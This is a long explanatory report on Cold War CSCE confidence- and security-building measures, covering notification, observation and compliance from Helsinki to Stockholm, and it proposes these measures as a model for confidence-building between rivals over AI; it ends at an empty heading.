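# CSCE confidence- and security-building measures as a model for AI confidence-building between rivals

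## What are confidence-building measures, and why would rivals agree to them?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps a state takes to let its rivals check that its military activities are not hostile, such as announcing an exercise weeks in advance. They do not limit the size of armies. In 1975, during the Cold War, 35 European and North American states agreed on the best-known set through the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Lachowski (2004) points out in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* that governments never settled on a common definition. One often-cited definition is "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats".

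The OSCE, the organisation that succeeded the CSCE, traces the measures of 1975 to a fear that large, recurring military exercises could hide a surprise attack. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the Warsaw Pact kept very large forces close together in Central Europe, and both rehearsed for war. An army that rehearses a war does much of what it would do to start one. Tanks leave their barracks, fuel and ammunition move forward, and headquarters go into the field. An observer across the border sees the same thing in either case until the shooting starts. The worry was reasonable, and it has outlived the Cold War. Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a case in which manoeuvres served as cover for aggression.

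A government that cannot tell a rival's military exercise from an attack may lose a war by dismissing a real attack, or start one by mobilising against an exercise.

### The security dilemma

Better intelligence would help with this only up to a point, because part of the problem is what political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard account, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few, if any, such harmless options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. No authority above states can enforce promises between them, so each has to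 consider what another could do and what its next leaders might want.

Misperception makes this worse. A government that knows its intentions are peaceful tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, and then takes any protest against its arms as a sign of guilt. Jervis's example is the US Senate's 1949 hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that a nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. He did not seem to consider that Soviet leaders might fear NATO without planning to attack anyone.

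Jervis sets out the logic with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. In terms of armaments, and with C for restraint and D for arming (a state's own choice comes first), each state ranks the outcomes CC, DC, DD, CD. Both sides like mutual restraint best, and they can still miss it, because restraint pays only if the other side is likely enough to show it as well. If *p* is the probability that it will, restraint has the higher expected value when

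*p* > (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

Suppose, for illustration, that CC is worth 10, DC 8, DD 5, and CD, which here means facing an attack unprepared, −20. A state should then hold back only if it is at least about 93% sure that its rival will too. Now suppose that it can count on several weeks' warning, enough to mobilise, so that the worst outcome is only −1. The threshold drops to 75%, even though the rival is no more trustworthy, because misjudging it would do less harm. Inspection can also give the state better grounds for its estimate of *p*.

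(None of this helps with a rival that would rather exploit restraint than return it. If DC ranks above CC, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round no value of *p* makes restraint the better choice.)

### What advance notice does

Under a rule that each side must announce any large exercise weeks ahead, with its size, place and dates, a state with peaceful intentions loses little, because it planned the exercise long ago and has no use for surprise. A state that wants to attack under cover of an exercise is worse off. If it announces the exercise and lies about it, its victim has a date, a place and a number of troops to compare with what satellites and foreign officers see. If it says nothing, the first unannounced column of tanks is itself a warning. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, calls this a double bind, in which the attacker either keeps to the rules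 and risks detection or breaks them and forfeits surprise. Turning away foreign observers or inspectors would also be a warning.

A confidence-building measure is useful because it makes it hard for a dishonest state to behave like an honest one. The two sides do not have to trust each other, so the word "confidence" is a little misleading.

Critics of the early measures argued that an attacker might notify an exercise correctly, even invite observers, and then strike during the calm that followed. Darilek concedes that the 1975 measures could not prevent this. The stricter rules of 1986 reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and some analysts still thought that a patient attacker could keep to the exercise calendar, sit through several inspections and attack anyway. Others replied that the chance of discovery was too great for any general staff to accept, and the Cold War ended before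 either view was tested.

Another doubt is whether rivals are in fact frightened rather than aggressive. Jervis warned in 1978 that a government which has learned to look for frightened rivals may fail to recognise an aggressive one, as Britain did with Hitler. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), he asked whether the East–West conflict fitted the theory and found it hard to say. Behaviour seldom settles the question, because hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile act. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to gain leverage over West Berlin, an apparently offensive aim, but he wanted that leverage partly for the apparently defensive purpose of shoring up East Germany. Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but cannot both have it, for instance because each feels safe only with the larger army.

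Advance notice is safer under this uncertainty than most friendly gestures. Unilateral restraint is a mistake if the rival turns out to be aggressive, but a notification rule still provides some warning. Notice does little good in the deep version of the dilemma, though, because a state that feels threatened by the size of its neighbour's army will not be reassured by knowing the army's schedule.

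### Arms control, verification and the three aims

Ordinary arms control limits the number of weapons a state may have, such as tanks or missiles. Lachowski calls this "structural" arms control and contrasts it with "operational" arms control, which deals with what armies do. CBMs are operational. For example, a state keeps all its tanks but tells its neighbours before it moves a large number of them.

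Verification means checking whether a state has kept a commitment. Inspectors can verify a treaty limit on forces by counting tanks, or verify a CBM by visiting an exercise to see whether it is as small as the host claimed. A CBM can also exist without verification, as those of 1975 did. In the 1980s the CSCE states added verification and adopted the term confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs) for measures that were militarily significant, verifiable and politically binding. "Politically binding" means that governments undertake to keep a commitment although it is not a treaty under international law.

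*Building Confidence and Security in Europe* (Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues, 1986), a RAND Corporation study, reduces the purposes that American and NATO officials had stated in public to three: less misunderstanding and miscalculation, less chance of a surprise attack, and less use of threatened force for political intimidation. Kosaka gives much the same list. Advance notice serves the first two purposes. A general staff is less likely to miscalculate when it can look up the exercise it sees on its screens, and the double bind described above makes surprise harder for an attacker.

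Requiring advance notice of military exercises can make intimidation harder. A government that masses troops on a neighbour's border to frighten it usually wants to do so at once, while the political crisis lasts. If it has to give several weeks' notice, it must either wait or openly break its word. Kosaka applies this to the Soviet Union's own allies, against whom Moscow claimed a right to intervene, and some scholars thought the main purpose of the first measures was to protect such states. Preventing intimidation was also the aim that the measures served least well. A threat, unlike a surprise attack, doesn't need secrecy, so a state making one has little reason to object to being observed. Darilek wrote that even the 1986 rules left room for large exercises in a crisis, because a state that called its exercise an alert had to give notice only when the exercise began.

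### Forerunners, 1955–1972

European armies invited foreign officers to their manoeuvres before the First World War. After the Second World War, the occupying powers in Germany exchanged military liaison missions to improve relations, and all of them soon used the missions to collect intelligence. This dual use, for building confidence and for gathering intelligence, came up again in nearly every later negotiation.

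US president Dwight D. Eisenhower made the first ambitious proposal at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955), he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The plan later became known as Open Skies. Eisenhower admitted that his experts knew of no inspection method that could confirm the elimination of nuclear weapons, so he proposed to start with a goal that inspection could achieve, guarding against a great surprise attack. Spy satellites did not exist yet, so the United States stood to learn a great deal. The Soviet government called the plan legalised espionage and rejected it. A similar treaty was not signed until 1992.

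In November 1958, experts from five NATO and five Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva for the Surprise Attack Conference, but they never got past discussing the agenda. According to Soviet broadcasts recorded by the CIA (1958), the chief American delegate, William Foster, treated the meeting as technical, avoided disarmament and political questions, and spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack rather than "preventing" it. The Soviet side wanted to include the political questions. When the talks adjourned on 18 December with no date for another session, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vassily Kuznetsov, complained that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information (N.Z. Press Association, *Conference at Geneva*). The dispute continued for decades, with Western governments asking for facts about forces while Eastern governments offered declarations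 and political restraints.

Foster gave his own explanation to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles a few weeks later. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* records his argument that Soviet secrecy was a military asset as well as a psychological quirk, because a hidden missile base is as good as an indestructible one. This is a difficulty for the claim that a peaceful state loses little by openness. A state may lose almost nothing by giving notice of an exercise, but one that relies on concealment loses a great deal by handing over a complete blueprint. Dulles did not expect detailed agreements to bring large cuts in armaments. "There must be confidence before arms can be reduced," he said, and he thought that safeguards against surprise attack might supply some of it.

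The two governments agreed on something much smaller. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them to the edge of nuclear war, they signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 that set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". It was meant to reduce the danger of "an accident, miscalculation, or surprise attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The link used teletype machines, not a red telephone, on a cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). American officials wanted to keep it for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*. Paris got its own line to Moscow in 1966 and London in 1967.

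In 1971 the two superpowers promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation. American and Soviet warships had also been harassing one another, sometimes with simulated attacks, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set operating procedures to make this rarer. Unlike advance notice, this type of CBM governs how forces behave when they meet.

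Compared with Open Skies, these agreements revealed very little about either side's forces. That is probably a major reason Moscow could sign them.

### The CSCE

All of those agreements were between two governments. The CSCE brought together 35 states: the United States, Canada, and every European state except Albania. Negotiators sorted its business into three "baskets": security, economic relations, and human contacts and the flow of information. Decisions needed consensus, so Malta could block a text as easily as the Soviet Union could. The neutral and non-aligned countries pressed hardest for military measures. They had no seat at the separate talks on troop cuts between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and they wanted something more substantial on security than a list of principles. Darilek notes that neither superpower was keen. The measures went into the first basket of the Helsinki Final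 Act, which the 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. The only firm measure was prior notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on 1 January 1995.

### Why the idea returned with AI

People who work on artificial intelligence took up CBMs because they saw a similar trap. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how armed forces might cut short the testing of AI systems because they suspect their rivals of doing so, leaving everyone with unsafe systems that nobody wanted. Software is also harder to count from outside than tanks, which leaves more room for miscalculation. CNAS wrote about military uses, but later proposals also cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, most of which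 come from private companies. A rough measure of such a model's scale is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A FLOP threshold could in principle trigger notification, as the 1975 threshold of 25,000 troops did for military exercises. Other proposals concern reporting AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorisation. The closest Cold War precedent for a duty to report them is the 1971 promise about nuclear accidents.

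## What did the Helsinki Final Act ask of armies, and did they comply?

The few pages on military matters in the Helsinki Final Act contain one firm rule and a longer list of voluntary measures. The rule required a state planning a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops to tell the other 34 signatories at least 21 days ahead. Both alliances followed it in most recorded cases. The clearest breach came in August 1981, when the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise next to Poland without saying how many troops would take part.

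### What the text required

The Final Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* set the 25,000-troop notification threshold for land forces, including amphibious and airborne troops. Ships and aircraft did not count towards it, so a state could exercise a fleet on its own without notifying anyone.

A notice went through the usual diplomatic channels and had to give:

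- the name of the manoeuvre, if it had one, and its general purpose
- the states taking part
- the type and numerical strength of the forces
- the area and the expected dates

States were also to give details, "if possible", of the units involved and how long they would be in the field. A government that arranged a manoeuvre at short notice had to inform the others "at the earliest possible opportunity" instead of 21 days ahead, and the text did not limit the acceptable reasons for short notice.

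For most signatories the rule applied to all their territory in Europe. States whose territory extended beyond Europe, in practice the Soviet Union and Turkey, had to report only manoeuvres within 250 km of a frontier facing or shared with another European signatory. Even within that strip, they did not have to report manoeuvres in areas that also bordered a non-European country outside the CSCE, as in parts of the Caucasus. The Soviet army could therefore hold an exercise of any size deep inside European Russia without reporting it.

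The other measures were looser. Under the Final Act, states "may also notify" others, especially nearby countries, of smaller manoeuvres. They "may, at their own discretion", give notice of major military movements, which meant moving large forces from one place to another. They also promised to study movements further and to encourage visits between their armed forces.

The Final Act says that states "will invite" each other to send observers, but only "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and it lets the host decide how many can come and on what conditions. It does not require states to invite observers to the manoeuvres they notify, so a government could announce an exercise of 60,000 troops, invite nobody, and still comply.

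### A promise on a "voluntary basis"

In the preamble, the signatories accept "the responsibility of each of them" to carry out notification according to the agreed criteria, but they also recognise that the measure "rests upon a voluntary basis". In October 1975, the Soviet weekly *New Times* cited the word "voluntary" to argue that none of the measures required automatic implementation.

Both superpowers had wanted that word, according to the US State Department's *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), a secret intelligence paper that Washington shared with its allies. The word kept notification from becoming a legal duty. But the paper also noted that states "will" notify major manoeuvres, whereas they only "may" notify smaller ones. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) likewise described the measures as a political commitment, made at the highest level, without legal force.

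Moscow behaved as though it agreed. Whatever *New Times* printed, the State Department's analysts saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union had ever considered leaving its major manoeuvres unannounced. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had praised the military measures in his speech at Helsinki, and keeping to them showed good faith towards a Final Act that he badly wanted. The CSCE states were also due to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to review one another's conduct, and a clean record of notices would be useful there. By October 1976 Brezhnev was claiming that the conference had approved the measures "on our initiative". (The American analysts called them "essentially an American invention", which was hardly more generous to the neutral countries that had pressed hardest for them.)

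### Why the numbers ended where they did

The West asked for 60 days' notice and the Soviet Union offered five. The final figure, 21 days, was much closer to the Soviet offer. Soviet negotiators would have preferred no specific military measures at all, but accepted these as one of the concessions needed to get the Final Act. They then bargained over details such as the threshold and the area covered to keep their obligations small.

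The officers who advised the Soviet delegation were more hostile than the diplomats. They suspected that the West wanted advance notice so that it could move intelligence-gathering equipment into place, and that foreign observers would also be there to gather intelligence. At times the officers could practically overrule their own negotiators. But in the last days of the talks, the Soviet leadership was in a hurry to finish and apparently cut the officers out, leaving the army with a text it still had serious reservations about.

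The Soviet side also held that only neighbouring countries needed reassurance about a manoeuvre. A strip along the frontier fits that view, and it was probably the most Moscow would concede while keeping most of its territory closed.

NATO, for its part, refused any measure that might hamper its exercises or its plans for reinforcing Europe, and it wanted to be able to judge compliance without burdensome verification. With a high threshold, a short notice period and no inspectors, the measures required little of either alliance, which made agreement possible in 1975.

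### The record of notices

NATO's study contains a tally from the signing of the Final Act to February 1979.

| Group | Manoeuvres above 25,000 troops notified | Of these, manoeuvres with observers invited | Smaller manoeuvres notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Warsaw Pact | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Neutral and non-aligned | 1 | 1 | 7 |

NATO concluded that every state had notified all its manoeuvres above the threshold. This conclusion deserves some weight because NATO had the most reason to find fault with the Warsaw Pact. A British count over a shorter period gives similar proportions. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of the British Parliament, the defence secretary reported seven such manoeuvres by NATO countries, six by the Warsaw Pact and one by a non-aligned state.

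The alliances differed more in what they did beyond the minimum. More than half of NATO's notices were for exercises too small to require one. The Warsaw Pact gave only two such notices, both from Hungary, which announced one manoeuvre a day ahead and the other on the day it began. NATO governments sometimes gave 24 to 34 days' notice with plenty of detail, while the Warsaw Pact otherwise gave 21 days' notice and very little detail. Romania, which argued for stronger measures at every CSCE meeting, had neither notified a manoeuvre nor accepted an invitation to watch one.

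By late January 1976, NATO countries had given notice of seven exercises, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1976). State Department analysts suspected that Moscow felt it was being rushed. Soviet newspapers conceded that NATO had given proper notice of its autumn exercises but complained that the exercises themselves violated the spirit of Helsinki.

The first Soviet notice followed the Final Act's terms literally. On Sunday, 4 January 1976, the Defence Ministry called in foreign military attachés to announce Kavkaz, an exercise of "about 25,000 troops" in the Caucasus that would start exactly 21 days later. The American analysts saw a bargain in which the Foreign Ministry got an exercise it could cite as proof of compliance, and the Defence Ministry got to choose a routine one in a minor military district and run everything itself. Kavkaz and Sever, a similar exercise near Leningrad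 that June, may both have involved well under 25,000 troops. If so, Moscow announced them mainly to improve its record.

In 1975 Western newspapers accused the Warsaw Pact of trimming its exercises to just under the notification threshold, but the State Department found no evidence of this. In September 1978 the Soviet Union even announced a manoeuvre in a part of the Caucasus where the Final Act did not call for notice.

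American officials also considered avoiding notice of Reforger, the exercise that brought American troops across the Atlantic to Europe. According to declassified cables described in Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, officials at the State and Defense Departments considered calling it a "movement" instead of a "manoeuvre", because movements needed no notice. Unredacted infers that Washington probably gave no notice of the exercises in 1983, when the NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed the Soviet military.

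That inference looks doubtful. NATO's list of notified manoeuvres includes Reforger 75, and a British minister told Parliament that NATO nations notified all their major manoeuvres above 25,000 troops (Hansard, *NATO exercises*). But the loophole existed, and the cables show officials looking for a way to use it within about a year of the signing. By 1979 no state on either side had notified a major movement as such, although some NATO notices of manoeuvres mentioned related movements.

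### What the observers saw

Kavkaz was also the first Soviet exercise under the Final Act to have foreign observers. Moscow invited Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia, a careful balance of two allies, two NATO members and one non-aligned state. The hosts were courteous but showed the observers little that related to a real manoeuvre.

According to NATO, this was the usual pattern at Warsaw Pact exercises. Observers often had only a few hours in total, with poor briefings and no freedom to move around, and watched staged demonstrations instead of the actual training. At NATO exercises they received detailed briefings, watched from fixed and mobile posts, talked to commanders and troops, and could use binoculars and sometimes cameras. NATO was judging its own exercises, so its account should be treated with some caution, but the neutral delegations at the Belgrade meeting, especially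 the Swiss, made the same complaint about the Warsaw Pact.

The East also had a fair complaint about NATO's invitations. NATO invited only representatives already accredited in Bonn to manoeuvres in West Germany, and the Soviet Union had no military attaché in Bonn until the autumn of 1976. The Soviet Union let the countries it invited send officers from home, and State Department analysts admitted that it was arguably more forthcoming than NATO on this point.

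Warsaw Pact states declined every invitation to NATO manoeuvres until the second half of 1977. NATO thought they did not want to seem to approve of exercises that their own press attacked. According to the American paper, Soviet commentators had cited the Turkish observers at Kavkaz as evidence that Moscow's intentions towards Turkey were peaceful, and they could expect Western newspapers to use a Soviet visit the same way.

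Soviet practice then improved for a while. The Soviet Union accepted its first invitation to a NATO exercise, invited more countries to its own exercises, including several NATO members, and gave observers somewhat better facilities. But it invited no observers to its manoeuvre in East Germany in July 1978 or to the Soviet–Czechoslovak one in Czechoslovakia in February 1979. Both host countries bordered West Germany, so NATO had particular reason to want to see these exercises.

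The improvement did not last. By July 1984, according to a British minister, the Warsaw Pact had not invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre since 1979 (Hansard, 1984). Notices of manoeuvres still arrived, including one for a combined land, air and sea exercise in 1984, held partly in East Germany with 60,000 troops (Hansard, 1987). As relations worsened, Moscow was readier to drop invitations, which the Final Act left to its goodwill, than notices, which it had firmly promised.

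### The Polish crisis and Zapad-81

In August 1980, strikes in Poland gave rise to Solidarity, an independent trade union, and the Soviet Union began pressing the Polish authorities to reverse course. NATO had a similar situation in mind when it decided in 1972 to seek military measures at the CSCE, citing among its concerns the Soviet habit of putting military pressure on other European states.

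The pressure on Poland included troops. NATO's June 1981 *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE*, which covers the seven months from October 1980, refers to "extensive military preparations and manoeuvres in and around Poland". NATO regarded these as an implicit violation of the Final Act's general principles, including its bans on threatening force and intervening in another state's affairs.

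Yet no state gave notice of a manoeuvre in those months, and NATO did not accuse Moscow of breaking the notification rule. It concluded that the available evidence did not show that the Soviet activity around Poland had been notifiable. This is the most damaging finding in the record, because it means a large army could threaten a neighbour for months without having to give notice, either by keeping each exercise below 25,000 troops or by massing forces without holding a manoeuvre.

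The Soviet Union did announce the next exercise, Zapad-81 ("West-81"), which ran from 4 to 12 September 1981. On 14 August, exactly 21 days before the start, it informed the CSCE states of manoeuvres in the Baltic Sea and in its Baltic and Byelorussian military districts, the second of which bordered Poland. The notice omitted the number of troops and the types of units. Western diplomats asked for both at the Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry in Moscow but received neither, according to the November edition of NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981).

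Humphrey Atkins, a British Foreign Office minister, complained to Parliament that the Soviet notice was in only the most general terms and lacked the detail the Final Act specified, according to Hansard (1982). Soviet press reports suggested that about 100,000 troops had taken part, four times the notification threshold. Moscow had invited no observers and still had not answered Western requests for more information five months later.

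The complaint about numbers was sound, because the text lists the strength of the forces among the things a notice "will contain", with no qualification. The complaint about types of units was weaker, because a notice had to give the type of forces but details of their components only "if possible". The Soviet Union had no duty to invite observers. So Moscow broke one clear requirement, but it frustrated the purpose of the measures much more in ways that the text allowed.

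Without the troop number, other states could not compare an exercise's announced size with what their satellites showed. They still knew that an exercise was due, which had some value, but a force twice as large as planned would not have contradicted the notice.

A complete notice would not have made the exercise less intimidating to Poland either, because the threat did not depend on secrecy. The Soviet government evidently let newspapers hint at the size of the force but would not state it to foreign diplomats.

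On 13 December 1981 the Polish authorities imposed martial law. The British government listed the mass detentions that followed as violations of the Final Act's human rights principle. The Act's military measures did not apply, because they covered manoeuvres and not a government's use of its own forces at home. NATO had warned in its 1979 study that such modest measures probably had little potential to help resolve a crisis.

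### What negotiators wanted to change

Western governments had begun asking for stronger rules well before the Polish crisis. The last sentence of the 1975 text allowed for "developing and enlarging measures" in the light of experience, and at the Belgrade meeting of 1977–78 the Western, neutral and Romanian delegations treated that sentence as a mandate to do so. The rest of the Warsaw Pact replied that two years was too little experience and that any extension would amend the Final Act. According to NATO's account of the debate, the two sides seemed to be at separate conferences, with the Eastern delegates talking about détente and disarmament while the others discussed notices and observers.

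Western delegations wanted, among other changes, to lower the threshold so that countries would give notice of smaller manoeuvres. Later events around Poland made the reason clear. Eastern countries resisted, and so did Switzerland, which feared for its own security and refused to announce manoeuvres of fewer than 18,000 troops. The neutral countries weakened their joint proposal to accommodate it. Moscow wanted to cap manoeuvres at 50,000 or 60,000 troops. NATO assumed that this would bind only the West, since only Western countries then held exercises on that scale, but the Soviet exercise Zapad-81 was evidently larger than either figure.

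In January 1978, France sought to extend coverage beyond the 250 km strip by proposing a new conference whose measures would apply "from the Atlantic to the Urals", as Kosaka recounts. The CSCE states accepted that zone in September 1983, at the end of their meeting in Madrid, and agreed that new measures must be verifiable. The US State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) calls the wider zone "a significant step", because the old rule had covered only the edge of Soviet territory.

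Observation was harder to argue about in 1978 because the Final Act explicitly gave the host discretion over it. When Western delegations proposed minimum standards for the treatment of observers, the Eastern side called this an infringement of the host's rights under the Final Act and mocked the West's interest in minor technical matters such as binoculars. Moscow later refused to invite any NATO observers, which strengthened the case for compulsory invitations. The 1986 rules introduced these for the larger exercises.

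The Final Act gave no state the right to check another's notice. The West had accepted this in 1975, partly to avoid burdensome verification. As a result, a year after Kavkaz, American intelligence analysts still could not say whether it had involved 25,000 troops or far fewer. When Atkins gave Parliament a figure for Zapad-81, he had to take it from the Soviet press.

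## How did notification, observation and inspection work under the Stockholm Document?

The Stockholm Document, which the 35 CSCE states adopted in September 1986 after more than two and a half years of talks, gave each state the right to inspect another's military exercises. From 1 January 1987, a state that doubted another's account of its exercises could send four inspectors. The other state could refuse only if it had already received its yearly quota of inspections. The document also required states to give earlier notice of exercises, including smaller ones than before, to invite observers and to provide a yearly calendar of planned exercises. Like the Final Act, it was politically binding, but it no longer described the measures as "voluntary".

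The US State Department's copy of the text carries the date 19 September, although the states reached agreement on the 22nd. Their mandate required the conference to end on the 19th, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and went on negotiating. Nine days after the real end, the head of the American delegation, Robert Barry, explained the outcome to Congress. The record of his testimony is the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). (Despite its name, the commission is an American body, whose members mostly sit in Congress and which monitors compliance with the Final Act.)

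Nineteen of the document's 104 paragraphs repeat and extend older promises not to threaten or use force. States applied these promises to their allies too, and Barry took this as a rejection of the Brezhnev doctrine, Moscow's claimed right to intervene in other communist countries. He had little faith in such promises and expected more from the specific requirements about exercises, because other governments could monitor compliance.

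### What states had to announce

The zone of application now covered the whole of Europe to the Urals. This settled an old argument about Soviet territory, because after 1986 distance from the frontier no longer exempted any Soviet exercise west of the Urals from notice. Barry claimed in a written answer to Congress that Moscow had given no notice of Zapad-81 on the ground that the exercise lay outside the 250 km strip. NATO's report of November 1981 records a notice on 14 August, and it is probably more reliable than an answer written five years later. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government that thought its exercise lay outside the strip could have treated the notice as a courtesy and left out the troop numbers.

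A state had to notify all the others in writing, at least 42 days ahead, of:

- a land exercise with at least 13,000 troops or at least 300 battle tanks
- an amphibious landing or a parachute drop with at least 3,000 troops
- a transfer of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks into the zone from outside, or a concentration of that size inside the zone

NATO had opened the talks by asking for 45 days, so it got almost all it wanted on timing.

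The tank figure covered armoured forces with fewer than 13,000 soldiers. For exercises, transfers and concentrations, the troops or tanks also had to be organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments, the next smaller units, so scattered battalions did not count, whatever their total. Barry told Congress that this requirement made the rule easier to verify, presumably because a foreign officer can recognise a division in the field more easily than count 13,000 people.

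The rule on transfers and concentrations closed the loophole that American officials had considered using for Reforger. American troops arriving in Europe in sufficient numbers now required notice, however Washington described them. The state where an activity took place had to give notice, even if none of its own soldiers took part.

The notice itself had become a long form. It had to give:

- the name and purpose of the activity, the states taking part and the level of command
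- the area, with geographical coordinates
- the dates, place and tactical purpose of each phase
- the number of troops, in total and for each state
- the number and type of divisions for each state
- the number of tanks and of anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles
- the number of artillery pieces and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more, and of helicopters by category
- the planned number of aircraft sorties (single flights by single aircraft), with their purpose
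- any support from ships' guns
- any change from the annual calendar, and any connection with other notifiable activities

The Stockholm Document covered aircraft only when they took part in a land exercise and the organisers planned at least 200 sorties. Like the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, it did not cover exercises held by a navy or air force on its own.

States could use satellites, observers or inspectors to check almost every item on the form against what was on the ground. Barry was annoyed that states had to give the number and type of divisions but not say which ones they were, although Western governments had routinely named theirs since 1975. A neighbour could therefore learn that two tank divisions would take part, but not which barracks they had left. NATO also sought, but did not get, an exchange of information about the organisation and location of forces in peacetime. Without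 that information, it is harder to tell whether a division in the field is out of place.

The words "single operational command" in the definition of an exercise left some room for evasion. A government could hold two exercises of 12,000 troops side by side under separate commands, and each would fall below the threshold. It would still have to explain to its neighbours why the exercises coincided, but it could argue that it had complied with the text.

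A bigger exception covered alerts, which are exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. From outside, an alert looks very much like the start of an attack. A host had to announce an alert above the thresholds only when the troops began to move, and had to invite observers only if the alert lasted more than 72 hours. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the West had asked for this exception because armies that fear a surprise attack need to practise responding to one. He also named it when the commission asked him about loopholes.

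### The annual calendar and the largest exercises

By 15 November each year, every state had to send the others a calendar of its notifiable activities for the following year. Each entry gave a rougher version of much of the later notice, including the expected number of troops, the area, the number and type of divisions, and a 14-day period in which the activity would begin. A state could change an entry at any time up to and including the notice. It could also add an unlisted exercise if it informed the others as soon as possible and kept such additions "as few as possible".

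States undertook not to hold a notifiable activity with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar. They also had to give preliminary information about activities of this size by 15 November two calendar years before the activity, a year ahead of the calendar. They could not hold an activity with more than 75,000 troops unless they had given this preliminary information.

The US State Department summarises these rules as requiring announcement one and two years in advance, which slightly overstates the notice required. An exercise with 50,000 troops on 1 January had to be listed in a calendar sent only 47 days before. One with 80,000 troops on the same date needed about 13 and a half months' notice. The full two years applied only to exercises late in the year.

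Even so, the rule would have been awkward for Moscow during the Polish crisis. Had the 1986 rules been in force, an exercise in September 1981 as large as Zapad-81, which reportedly involved about 100,000 troops, would have required notice by 15 November 1979, nine months before the Polish strikes began. The Soviet Union could have held Zapad-81 only by planning it long before, for other reasons, or by openly breaking the rule. The document limited how quickly a state could stage a very large show of force without breaking the rules, though not how many troops it could have.

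A state could still make a smaller show of force, for example by bringing 39,000 troops to a neighbour's border with 42 days' notice. It is also unclear whether the paragraphs on large exercises cover alerts. They make no exception for alerts, but they apply only to activities "subject to prior notification", and a host could argue that an alert was not.

### What hosts had to show observers

Observation became compulsory at 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and parachute drops. Exercises between 13,000 and 17,000 troops required notice but no observers. The host had to invite all 34 other states when it gave notice, so it could no longer invite only a few that suited it, as Moscow had done for Kavkaz. Each state could send two observers, military or civilian, and had 21 days to reply.

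(Readers who look up the text may find a different figure. The CVCE's online transcription, on a website for European history, prints "7,000" in paragraph 38.4. This is a misprint. The official conference text reprinted with Barry's testimony has 17,000, as does the State Department's copy, and a threshold of 7,000 would make no sense in a paragraph about land exercises that become notifiable only at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.)

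The rules on what observers could see follow the complaints of the previous ten years quite closely. *The Stockholm Talks*, a paper published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington days before the conference opened in January 1984, accused the Soviet hosts of handing Western observers defective binoculars. The Stockholm Document required hosts to provide "appropriate observation equipment" and to let observers use their own binoculars once the hosts had examined and approved them.

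A host also had to:

- brief the observers at the start on the purpose and phases of the exercise, and on any changes since the notice
- give them a map of the area, at a scale no coarser than 1:500,000, on which one centimetre represents five kilometres
- brief them every day on how the exercise was developing and tell them where they were
- let them see the major combat units of each division taking part
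- treat observers from all states equally
- let them contact their embassies

The programme had to last as long as troop numbers stayed at or above the observation threshold. This was meant to prevent visits of only a few hours, which NATO had complained about. Visits to individual units, and conversations with commanders and soldiers, were required only "whenever possible".

Hosts kept a good deal of control over observation. They wrote the programme, provided the transport and guided the observers, who had to follow instructions. They did not have to show restricted locations, installations or defence sites, and had to grant requests to see something extra only "if possible". Observers could judge fairly well whether a declared exercise matched its notice and looked like training, but they could learn nothing about a division 200 km away that the host had not mentioned, because they travelled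 only where the host took them.

Lundin (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, recalls that Western military leaders, too, worried about observers attending their exercises, which rehearsed the reinforcement of West Germany. He was a Swedish diplomat at the time and attended several of these exercises.

### How an inspection worked

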